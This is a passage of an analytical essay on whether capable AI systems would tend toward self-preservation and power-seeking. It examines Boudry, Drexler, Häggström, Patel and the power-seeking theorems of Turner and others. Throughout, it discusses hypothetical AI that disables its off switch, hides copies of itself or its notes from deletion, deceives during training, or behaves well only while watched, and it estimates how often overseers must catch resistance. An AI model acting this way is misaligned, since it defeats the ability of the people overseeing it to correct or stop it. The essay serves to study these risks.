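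The three also argue that people will be able to judge complex evolving systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry thinks this is probably true, but points out that breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. The comparison partly supports him, since the breeders did get tame animals, but they also got side effects, such as herding dogs that try to round up children. AI developers select for both obedience and success at difficult tasks, and selecting for success could produce a persistence that obedience doesn't fully restrain. Unlike a dog, an AI system might also work out what its developers are looking for and behave well only while they are choosing among systems.

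A related disagreement is about deception, which the three say already emerges from training. For Boudry, real deception has to benefit the deceiver. A moth whose wings mimic something else counts, even though it has no intentions, because the mimicry helps its genes spread. Whether a deployed language model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies, so he regards its lies as only the appearance of deception. This definition leaves out the cases that worry people like Russell. A robot that would never reproduce could still hide that it had disabled its off switch, because hiding this would help it fetch the coffee. Boudry limits his claim to deployed models. During training, a deception that earns a high score does become more likely to recur.

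The two sides agree on one policy, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators first need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. If such agents did spread, the ones that resisted deletion would become more common, whether or not they reasoned about what would help them achieve their goals. AI systems could therefore evolve a survival drive even if the convergence argument were wrong.

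*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* makes a much stronger claim, that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate with no human help and keep getting better at it. This is reasonable as a claim about evolution, but it gives no assurance that a single powerful system that never copies itself would be safe. Such a system could still have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

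### Goals that end with the task

Boudry's most direct answer to the coffee robot example is that a program's goal ends with its task. A system that waits for input, like Kaplan's superintelligent AI, would then have nothing to protect between tasks.

An AI that waits for instructions could still have something to protect during a task, and how much depends on the task. An AI that spends ten seconds summarizing a report has little to gain from extra resources, and there is little time in which anyone might stop it. An AI that manages a company's deliveries for a year has far more to gain, and there is far more time in which someone might stop it. Waiting for instructions is therefore a good protection only if the instructions are limited, and a reader of Boudry's essay has objected that AI agents are taking on longer and longer tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues,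 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour. If that is right, narrow goals may not be enough for the most difficult work.

In Human Progress, Boudry recommends that developers make every goal conditional and time-bounded, so that the system pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions. He also suggests a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system ever resists shutdown or reprogramming.

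These conditions are meant to make the goal safe, but their exact form can give the system a reason to keep running. Suppose a system earns 10 points for every hour of useful work, and only while it is running. If someone stops it three hours into an eight-hour job, it gets 30 points instead of 80, so it has 50 points to gain by staying on. A designer could remove this reason by crediting the system with the points it would lose whenever someone stops it.

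The clause about resistance works better, at least on paper. The coffee robot's chance of success was 0.9 if it resisted and 0.05 if it didn't. If the clause always applies, resisting is worth nothing and the robot accepts the shutdown. But suppose the reward falls to zero only when somebody notices the resistance, which happens with probability p. Leaving aside any other cost, the robot resists whenever

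(1 − p) × 0.9V > 0.05V, which means p < 0.94, approximately

The overseers would have to catch more than about 94% of attempts. This threshold doesn't depend on V, the value of the goal, so the clause is more robust than a fixed penalty, which a more valuable task would weaken. If the robot itself cared about not resisting, it would obey even when nobody was watching.

The hard part is getting a system to care about this. Boudry writes about the goals people "encode" in AI systems, but a model can earn high rewards in training without adopting the goal its developers intended. His argument shows that a very capable system with safely limited goals is possible. This refutes the claim that intelligence makes self-preservation inevitable, but developers would still need to know how to produce such a system reliably.

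### Systems with no unified self

Kaplan's superintelligent AI is a single machine. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether powerful AI will take that form. In passages that Boudry quotes, Drexler describes compound systems in which dozens of models might start up on demand and do brief tasks, with no persistent entity uniting them. Self-preservation seems to be of little use to a model that exists for a few seconds.

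Séb Krier of Google DeepMind has made a similar criticism of Plan A, an optimistic scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. He says it assumes AI capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own." The group answered that people at the leading AI companies routinely talk about AI motivations because this helps them predict behaviour, and that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry replies that Krier was asking whether any one of those AIs would be coherent enough to count as a single agent, not how many there would be.

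Boudry seems to be right about what Krier meant. But the group's point about prediction is good, because a system can behave as though it has a goal without having anything like a self. Ant colonies find food and defend their nests even though no ant is in charge. If we can predict a compound AI system's behaviour better by treating it as one agent than by studying its parts separately, it is reasonable to do so.

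The convergence argument also applies when a task continues but nothing working on it wants to continue existing. Bostrom made a similar point about software that can copy itself, where no particular copy has to survive. A thousand short-lived models could work on a construction project in turn, each reading a shared file of notes, carrying out one step, updating the file and shutting down. None of them has any reason to preserve itself. But one might add an instruction to keep a spare copy of the notes where nobody will delete it, and later models might follow that instruction because it helps the project.

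Drexler's argument works best where the models share no lasting task. If one model translates a paragraph and another checks an invoice, they have nothing shared to protect. Dividing the work also gives people more chances to intervene, since they can read the models' notes, limit what each model may do and have separate models check the results. But an organization that wants to finish a year-long project has an incentive to let notes, accounts and permissions persist from one model to the next, and each makes the models together behave more like a single agent.

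## How far intelligence resembles physical strength

Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns and claws. An everyday version of the comparison is that intelligence is like physical strength, which can help a nurse lift a patient or a robber break down a door. We can infer something about what people could do from how much they can lift, but very little about what they want. If intelligence is like this, a much more intelligent machine could do more without being any more inclined to seize power.

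Alexander also compares the two in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), but to show that "intelligence" is a useful word even though it covers a loose bundle of abilities. Grip strength in one hand correlates at 0.76 with grip strength in the other, and verbal scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72 with maths scores. He also imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Whoever opens it can become stronger still, much as AI might help to build better AI. But being able to open the box doesn't make anyone want steroids, so the example also fits the view that intelligence has no direction of its own.

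### Strength and aggression

Some evidence links physical strength to aggression in men. *Handgrip Strength as a Darwinian Fitness Indicator in Men* (Gallup and Fink, 2018) lists six studies that compared men's grip strength with their self-reported aggression. Five found that stronger men reported more aggression, and one found no effect. The studies that included women found no such link among the women.

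These correlations don't show that strength causes aggression. In another study that Gallup and Fink describe, boys who were more aggressive and antisocial in childhood gained more grip strength in adolescence. Male hormones may also contribute to both traits. They help build muscle, and Zador and LeCun suggest in Scientific American that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

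Another possible explanation is that strength changes which methods work. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that stronger men are more prone to anger, feel entitled to better treatment and win more of their conflicts. Its researchers think this is because strength gave men bargaining power in ancestral groups. Aaron Sell, a researcher there, told the university's news office that stronger men's approval of force in personal disputes could also have been "learned by payoffs". That can't be the whole explanation, because stronger men are also more supportive of military force, where their own muscles make no difference.

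But if learning from results explains part of the pattern, two men could want the same thing and the stronger one would still use force more often, because it had worked for him more often. Strength would have changed his behaviour without giving him a new goal. This is close to the convergence argument's claim about intelligence, and AI systems trained by reinforcement learning also learn from results.

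### One errand for two assistants

Strength mostly helps people carry out a plan they have already chosen, while intelligence also helps them choose the plan. Instrumental convergence is a claim about means, the part of behaviour that intelligence affects most.

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant to fetch six heavy boxes of records from a depot across town before it closes. An ordinary assistant would need three trips and might not finish in time. The table shows some new options that a much stronger or a much cleverer assistant might find.

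| New option | Who finds it | When else it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carry all six boxes in one trip | The stronger assistant | When there is something heavy to carry |
| Force the gate if the depot has closed | The stronger assistant | When there is a barrier in the way |
| Ring the depot to check when it closes | The cleverer assistant | On most errands |
| Get the company card and hire a van | The cleverer assistant | On almost any errand that money could speed up |
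| Get a signed letter, so that the clerk needn't consult the owner | The cleverer assistant | On most errands that need someone's permission |
| Switch off the phone, so that the owner can't cancel the errand | The cleverer assistant | On any errand that the owner might cancel |

The card, the letter and the phone give the cleverer assistant money, authority and freedom from interruption. The assistant could think of getting these without wanting them for their own sake, and would have thought of much the same things if sent to collect a wedding cake.

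An assistant chooses the plan that best serves their goal from the plans they have thought of and could carry out. Strength increases the number of plans they could carry out, and intelligence increases the number they think of. Neither needs to change the goal, so the comparison with strength is right about goals. But either can change which plan the assistant chooses, even when the goal stays the same. Intelligence can also increase the number of plans the assistant could carry out, since an assistant who thinks of hiring a van no longer needs to be strong to move a heavy load.

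Thinking of a plan is different from choosing it. An assistant who cares only about delivering boxes has a reason to switch off their phone, because the owner could call to cancel the delivery. A robot that cares only about fetching coffee has the same reason to disable its off switch. An assistant who cares about what the owner wants has no such reason, because with the phone off they might deliver boxes the owner no longer wants. More intelligence would help the first assistant find better ways to avoid being stopped, and the second find better ways to stay in touch.

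### Who directs the capability

A muscle can't do anything useful until someone directs it, and much of today's AI is similar. Drexler, in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems rather than an entity. He points out that we call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. In people the two abilities always go together, but developers can train an AI system, test it and then deploy it without letting it learn any more. He concludes that even superintelligent AI could be "a manageable pool of resources", and that the main question is therefore what people should do with it.

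This seems a good description of a translation model, which is rather like a forklift without a driver, but an AI agent is more like a forklift that comes with its own driver. Drexler accepts in a footnote that powerful agents are possible and will cause security problems, but says their value is "surprisingly small" because other ways to organize AI are equally capable and easier to manage.

AI companies appear to find agents very valuable. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from using around $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.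 Drexler could still be right that other arrangements would do the same work, but companies are adopting agents before that question is settled.

### Whether the danger case uses "intelligence" in two senses

Greater intelligence, unlike greater strength, might give people a reason to reconsider what they use it for. Müller and Cannon think the case for existential risk from AI overlooks this. They reconstruct that case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only because they read the first as about general intelligence and the second as about instrumental intelligence, which only finds means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

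Müller and Cannon argue that using the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout does not repair the argument. The Go program AlphaGo is already superhuman at reaching its goal, they reply, but it is no threat to anyone because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to start thinking about its power supply or its opponent's weaknesses. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They regard this ability to step back as part of general intelligence, and see no reason why an AI that had it would not question its own goal. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they call the line between such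 thoughts arbitrary.

A similar disagreement arose when Russell debated the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do one simple task would lack common sense, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* suggests that they meant different things by "intelligence". Refusing to call the machine's intelligence superhuman wouldn't make it safer, and whether anyone could build such a machine is a separate question.

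In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would help it reject the idea. It could also consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games, the claim is false whenever the killing wouldn't affect its wins. If it means more suffering, the program might agree with the claim but have no reason to care.

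Häggström applies the same reasoning to an AI that reconsiders its goal. A paperclip maximizer that asked whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal could judge this only by the number of paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal, like Bostrom's pi-calculating agent. But he allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer switches to preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

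This reply seems to draw the distinction in the right place. A program only has to predict what will happen to see that being turned off would prevent a win, but it needs some standard besides winning to conclude that something else matters more. Even the general gives up the battle to win the war, so her ability to step back still serves an aim she hasn't questioned.

Häggström's reply is weaker where it assumes that a superintelligent AI would have one stable final goal. He thinks humans change their goals partly because they are unsure what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI that learned from a lot of human writing might be similarly unsure, and reflection could then change what it pursues, for better or worse.

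Häggström also accepts that the argument would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical that all three are true. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that they were should cut their estimate of the risk by at most 30%, and by less if the true morality might not favour human survival. If it required maximising pleasure, for example, a superintelligent AI might have reason to replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

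### Cleverness, authority and trust

The cleverer assistant's plan would fail if the owner refused to hand over the company card. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from brilliant scheming. When he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. By that definition, Patel writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

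The Stalin example is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition than it looks, because Stalin's command of the Soviet state was part of his environment rather than his mind. Their measure adds up an agent's performance over many environments, so it would also count how well he would have done as a steam engineer or a penniless migrant.

MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, criticizes people who say that success takes more than intelligence "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". It also argues that guns and money exist because human minds came up with them. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* accepts that the most politically powerful people aren't the smartest, but suggests that politicians may be smarter than they seem, because most people don't think of the mental side of charisma as intelligence.

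Yudkowsky compares humans with other animals, while Patel compares humans with one another. Yudkowsky's comparison seems more relevant to an AI far more capable than any person. But Patel's point about cooperation also applies between species. A lone human without tools is no match for a lion, and people came to dominate other animals by working together and passing on what they learned.

AI systems might be very good at cooperating. A reader replying to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of one model pursuing shared goals, each with a great physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for people. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* predicts that such copies would work together far more coherently than any corporation. At first, they would still need people to give them authority, as the assistant needs the card.

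Patel doesn't deny that AI could seek power, but he doubts that training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding teaches it much of the skill needed to gain power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than expecting a single AI to outthink everyone. But successful automated firms would have money, contracts and influence without having to outwit anyone.

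Patel has since shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November he predicted that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. If that includes politics and negotiation, the gap between technical and social skill will not last long. He still considers current AI narrow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

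In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, an AI might not need a politician's experience of the world to become dangerous.

Intelligence and physical strength are quite similar in how they relate to power. Being strong doesn't put weightlifters in charge of countries, though armies sometimes decide who governs. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a capable person or machine is ambitious. But it doesn't show how many different goals would give an agent reason to seek money, authority and freedom from interruption. Researchers have tried to establish that mathematically.

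## What the mathematical theorems on power-seeking prove

The best-known theorems on this question use a simple model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen and an action is a move in some direction. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

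In this model, future rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. If the discount rate, written γ (gamma), is 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as one now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. If γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

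Turner, Smith and colleagues used this model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final conference version 2021) to work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They hoped to clarify the dispute that set people like Omohundro and Bostrom against people like Pinker, Zador and LeCun.

### Power as an average over goals

To measure how much power an agent has in a state s, Turner and colleagues consider many possible reward functions, work out how well the agent could do from s under each one, and average the results:

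POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in state s. V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect under R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, because the total can grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

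One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. An agent can gain power at one step and give it up at the next, as people earn money and then spend it. The definition doesn't mention other people, so an agent can gain power in this sense without taking any from anyone else.

### Staying on or shutting down

Suppose a robot has to choose between shutting down and staying on. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in any of n end states, such as sitting in the kitchen or the garden. Shutdown is one more end state. The reward for each end state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the robot cares only about where it ends up.

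Each of the n + 1 end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best choice with probability 1/(n + 1).

A robot that shuts down has only one possible reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. A robot that stays on can choose the highest of n rewards. The probability that all n of them are below some number x is xⁿ, so the highest is on average

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

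| End states open to a robot that stays on | Chance that shutdown is best | Power if it stays on | Power if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 |

Most of these reward functions favour staying on, although none of them rewards it directly. With three end states, however, a quarter of the possible goals would lead the robot to shut itself down unprompted.

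The result also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post that explains the paper, Turner describes a game in which an agent can take some candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. This is the robot's choice with n = 2 and candy in place of shutdown. Waiting is best for half of all reward functions if the agent cares only about the next step, and for two thirds if it cares a lot about the future. This fits Bostrom's assumption that the agent's goal extends some way into the future.

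An early version of the theorems assumed random rewards, which is unrealistic because no company chooses its robot's goal at random. The published version instead compares each reward function with rearranged versions of itself.

### Larger and smaller sets of options

In a simple example, an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down, and it can't undo its choice. Each room has a near spot and a far spot. In the right-hand room the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. In the left-hand room it can stay at the near spot, but it has to leave the far spot as soon as it gets there.

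If we relabel the spots on the left with the names of the spots on the right, the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. In the paper's terms, the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left. They also include one more, staying at the far spot. With uniform random rewards and a very patient agent, power is 2/3 at the near spot on the right, 7/12 at the near spot on the left and 1/2 in shutdown.

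Swapping the rewards between the rooms, spot for spot, turns any reward function that makes the left-hand room better into one that makes the right-hand room better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so among all the rearrangements of a given reward function, at least as many favour the right as favour the left, which is what "most" means in the theorems.

The first main result generalizes this. If the options in one state contain a copy of the options in another, then the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. The action that leads to the larger set of options is also optimal for most of them, provided that the agent can't reach the states in either set by some other action. This holds at every discount rate. "Most" here means that at least as many reward functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one, so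 a tie is possible. In some cases strictly more favor the larger set, if the extra options include one that would be the single best choice under some reward function.

Real environments rarely contain such exact copies. The other main result needs weaker assumptions about the environment, but it applies only to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the state the agent finally stays in or the loop of states it finally repeats. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in larger sets of these final states and loops than in smaller ones. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, a ghost's touch leads to one game-over screen, while survival leaves thousands of possible endings. Most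 reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghost, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

The definition of power doesn't guarantee that an agent does best by seeking it. In one of the paper's examples, going north keeps three end states open, and going north-east leads more directly to two of those three. Going north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because the northern route to the two shared end states is a detour. Similarly, someone at an airport can reach more places than someone at a bus stop, but a person visiting the next village should take the bus.

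The theorems apply to agents that act optimally and can see the whole state of an environment with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

Real agents don't know the best policy for most goals. For example, some policy would have a lottery player buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the player has the power to win, since they don't know which ticket that is. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces the assumption of optimality with a property called retargetability.

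Their example is a version of Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. The table shows what three kinds of agent do in each case. The maximizer picks the ending with the highest value, the minimizer picks the ending with the lowest, and the satisficer picks at random among endings worth at least 3.

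| Value of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Dies | Survives | Even chance |
| 10, 0, 5 | Dies | Survives | Even chance |
| 5, 10, 0 | Survives | Survives | Even chance |
| 5, 0, 10 | Survives | Survives | Even chance |
| 0, 10, 5 | Survives | Dies | Survives |
| 0, 5, 10 | Survives | Dies | Survives |

The maximizer and the minimizer each survive in four cases out of six. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive. Whenever the maximizer or the minimizer chooses death, swapping the value of death with the value of either fruit makes it choose survival. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever the values are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

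The general theorem is that if n different swaps of this kind would each change an agent's choice from A to B, and they always produce different results, then at least n times as many settings of the agent's goal lead to B as to A. For the robot with nine end states, at least nine times as many goals lead it to stay on as to shut down, which agrees with the probabilities of 9/10 and 1/10 in the table above.

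Turner and Tadepalli then apply this to training methods, using the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. An older learning method, DQN, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No change in the rewards for treasure can make it learn to leave, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. A method that can explore the next three rooms will learn either to stay in the first room for a key or to leave for a sword, depending on which is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, because much of what makes a method good is that it can train a system for many different tasks.

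This result bears on the view that intelligence has no direction of its own. A weak system does much the same thing whatever goal its developers give it, while a more capable one can do very different things depending on its goal. Greater capability therefore makes the choice of goal matter more, even though it doesn't supply the goal. And if most of the things a capable system could do require it to keep running, most goals will lead it to keep running.

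The theorem is so general that its title may be an overstatement. Even an agent that picks an ending at random will usually survive, because most endings involve survival, and few people would call that seeking power. The agent must still be able to reach the ending it picks. As Turner and Tadepalli point out, driving to a randomly chosen destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

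Whether a count shows that agents tend to survive can also depend on whether they choose by final outcomes. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose that every other action leads to death. An agent that chooses among final outcomes will usually climb down, because most outcomes require it to be alive. An agent that chooses by the reward attached to the first action itself will usually die, because at least four times as many reward functions favour the other actions as favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli find the second kind of agent less worrying, and also less useful.

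### Agents shaped by training

Developers don't pick goals at random, and training rules out many of the goals a system might otherwise have. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes this into account by considering only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those for which everything the trained agent does in the training situations would be optimal.

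Several goals can fit the same training. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end would have produced the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the trained agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. In training, the agent never visited the shutdown state or any of the states it could now reach by carrying on. The rewards a goal assigns to these states therefore didn't affect training, so we can rearrange them and the goal will still be just as compatible with that training. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to makes carrying on better. If there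 are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This is 3/4 with three states and 9/10 with nine, as it was for the robot.

The proof relies on six simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal in training, and this goal is picked at random from those compatible with the training. The numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, and the agent gives future rewards a lot of weight. Finally, the new situation leads only to states that the agent did not encounter in training.

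Some of these assumptions favour staying on. In the model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the rewards for other states repeatedly. Since no reward is negative, continuing never lowers its total. If some states had negative rewards, more goals would favour shutting down. The last assumption is also hard to satisfy, because an office assistant's new situations usually have a lot in common with its old ones. If developers had trained it on realistic requests to shut down, that training would at least partly constrain the rewards for shutdown.

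But the paper does show that good behaviour in training may not determine how a system behaves later. An agent that does well on a thousand training tasks may still have a goal that would make it misbehave in new situations, because its success rules out only the goals that would have made it do badly on those tasks.

### Whether avoiding shutdown leads to taking power

Thorstad listed five challenges to theorems like these in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In June 2026 he raised three against Turner and colleagues.

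He objects that their results are about shutdown, whereas the argument for existential danger needs a claim about disempowering humanity. An AI that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to resist being switched off, but having that reason doesn't imply wanting to disempower people. Power in the theorems' sense is also compatible with harmless goals, since an agent could put itself in the best possible position to save the whales or drink green tea. Keeping its options open might even give it a reason to leave people alone because, as Gallow argues, a world with fewer other agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

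Thorstad is right about what the theorems establish. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others. The best reply is that people have already lost control of a system that successfully resists shutdown, because the off switch is how they would stop it if its goal turned out to be harmful.

How far the loss would spread depends on what the system had to do to keep running. An AI that could hide a copy of itself might have no further reason to interfere with anyone. But if people kept finding and deleting the copies, it would have a reason to make those people less able to do so. The AI's opportunities also matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that convergence results are more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. The theorems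 cover none of this, because their models contain no people who respond to what the agent does.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the same kind of counting would make AI easy to control. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely among these states, but it can never leave Dreamland. It only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep.

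If Dreamland contains 97 of the 100 end states and rewards are assigned at random, there is a 97% chance that the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland. The same reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown would then lead us to expect nearly all of them to go to Dreamland and stay there forever.

Thorstad thinks either answer is bad for the theorems. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers could solve the problem by telling them about it. If agents would notice that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do, and we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

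It seems right that agents would not choose Dreamland merely because it has many states. Suppose a goal gives all 97 of its states the same reward. They then count as a single state, and the chance that Dreamland is best falls from 97% to 25%, the same as for shutdown. The chance therefore depends on how many differences between states affect the agent's reward, however many states a modeller draws. People mostly want AI systems to have goals about the outside world, such as making coffee, earning profits or curing diseases. For these goals, counting sheep in Dreamland is about as useless as being switched off, so an agent has reason to avoid both.

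This reply preserves the conclusion, but it relies on a judgement about which goals AI systems are likely to have. The theorems were attractive because they seemed not to need such a judgement.

There are also practical reasons to doubt that Dreamland would keep anyone safe. A company whose robot retreated to Dreamland would retrain it until it did some work, so the robots in use would be those that Dreamland didn't attract. The model also assumes that nothing can interrupt an agent in Dreamland, but a real Dreamland would run on a computer that somebody could unplug. An agent that valued being there would therefore have a reason to protect the computer.

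### What relabelled goals say about real ones

The strongest objection seems to be to relabelling itself. When Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour staying on, they mean most rearrangements of a given reward function. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, and in 18 of them his favourite action would be a crime. This is the same three quarters as for the robot with three end states. But nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of growing up to be a criminal, or that the chance would rise if we added more crimes to the list, because his upbringing did not shape his values at random. He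 thinks an AI with a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonably good training data would not get its values at random either.

Krakovna and Kramar answer part of Thorstad's objection, because they rearrange only the rewards that training left open. Thorstad's upbringing dealt with robbing old ladies, or with very similar acts, but an AI's training might not include anything like the chance to disable its supervisors. Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training picks at random among the remaining goals, which is what Thorstad doubts.

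Turner has good evidence that counting the possible functions doesn't reveal which ones training favours. His 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of sums. Of the functions that fit the sample, vastly more get most other sums wrong than get most of them right. If training picked among these functions at random, the network would almost certainly be useless on new sums. But such networks do learn to add, so training strongly favours some functions over others.

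However, the functions that training favours aren't always the ones developers want. The CoinRun agent also learned a behaviour that carried over smoothly to new levels, but that behaviour was running to the end. The addition example is a good reason not to expect danger just because dangerous goals outnumber safe ones, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that training will produce safe goals.

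A better reply to Thorstad would explain why training might favour goals that lead to power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) attempts this. It considers a system that has a broad goal its developers don't want and that expects them to penalize bad behaviour. The system behaves well during training because this serves its goal, and the high reward it earns then reinforces that goal. This argument involves no counting, but it assumes the system already has this goal and understands its situation, so it does more to explain why a bad goal would persist than how it would arise.

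### Turner's reassessment

Turner now thinks his theorems have little to do with the risks from real AI systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his online post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." In the 2024 memo he calls himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, citing *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and the paper with Tadepalli. He also says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems.

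His main reason is that the earlier work treats a reward function as the trained agent's goal. In modern reinforcement learning, he argues, reward mostly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. So even if the optimal policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown, training a robot with one of those functions need not make it avoid shutdown.

Turner has also come to agree with a critic who told him that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The critic pointed out that the best human brain for having descendants would probably contain huge amounts of knowledge at birth, and that we can't learn from this how people actually behave. At the time, Turner defended the theorems as a first step, arguing that optimal agents are easier to understand than realistic ones and that the complications can be added later. Starting with a simple case is often sensible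 in science, but it works badly if that case differs from the real one in the respect that matters, and here the theorems leave out how an agent gets its goal.

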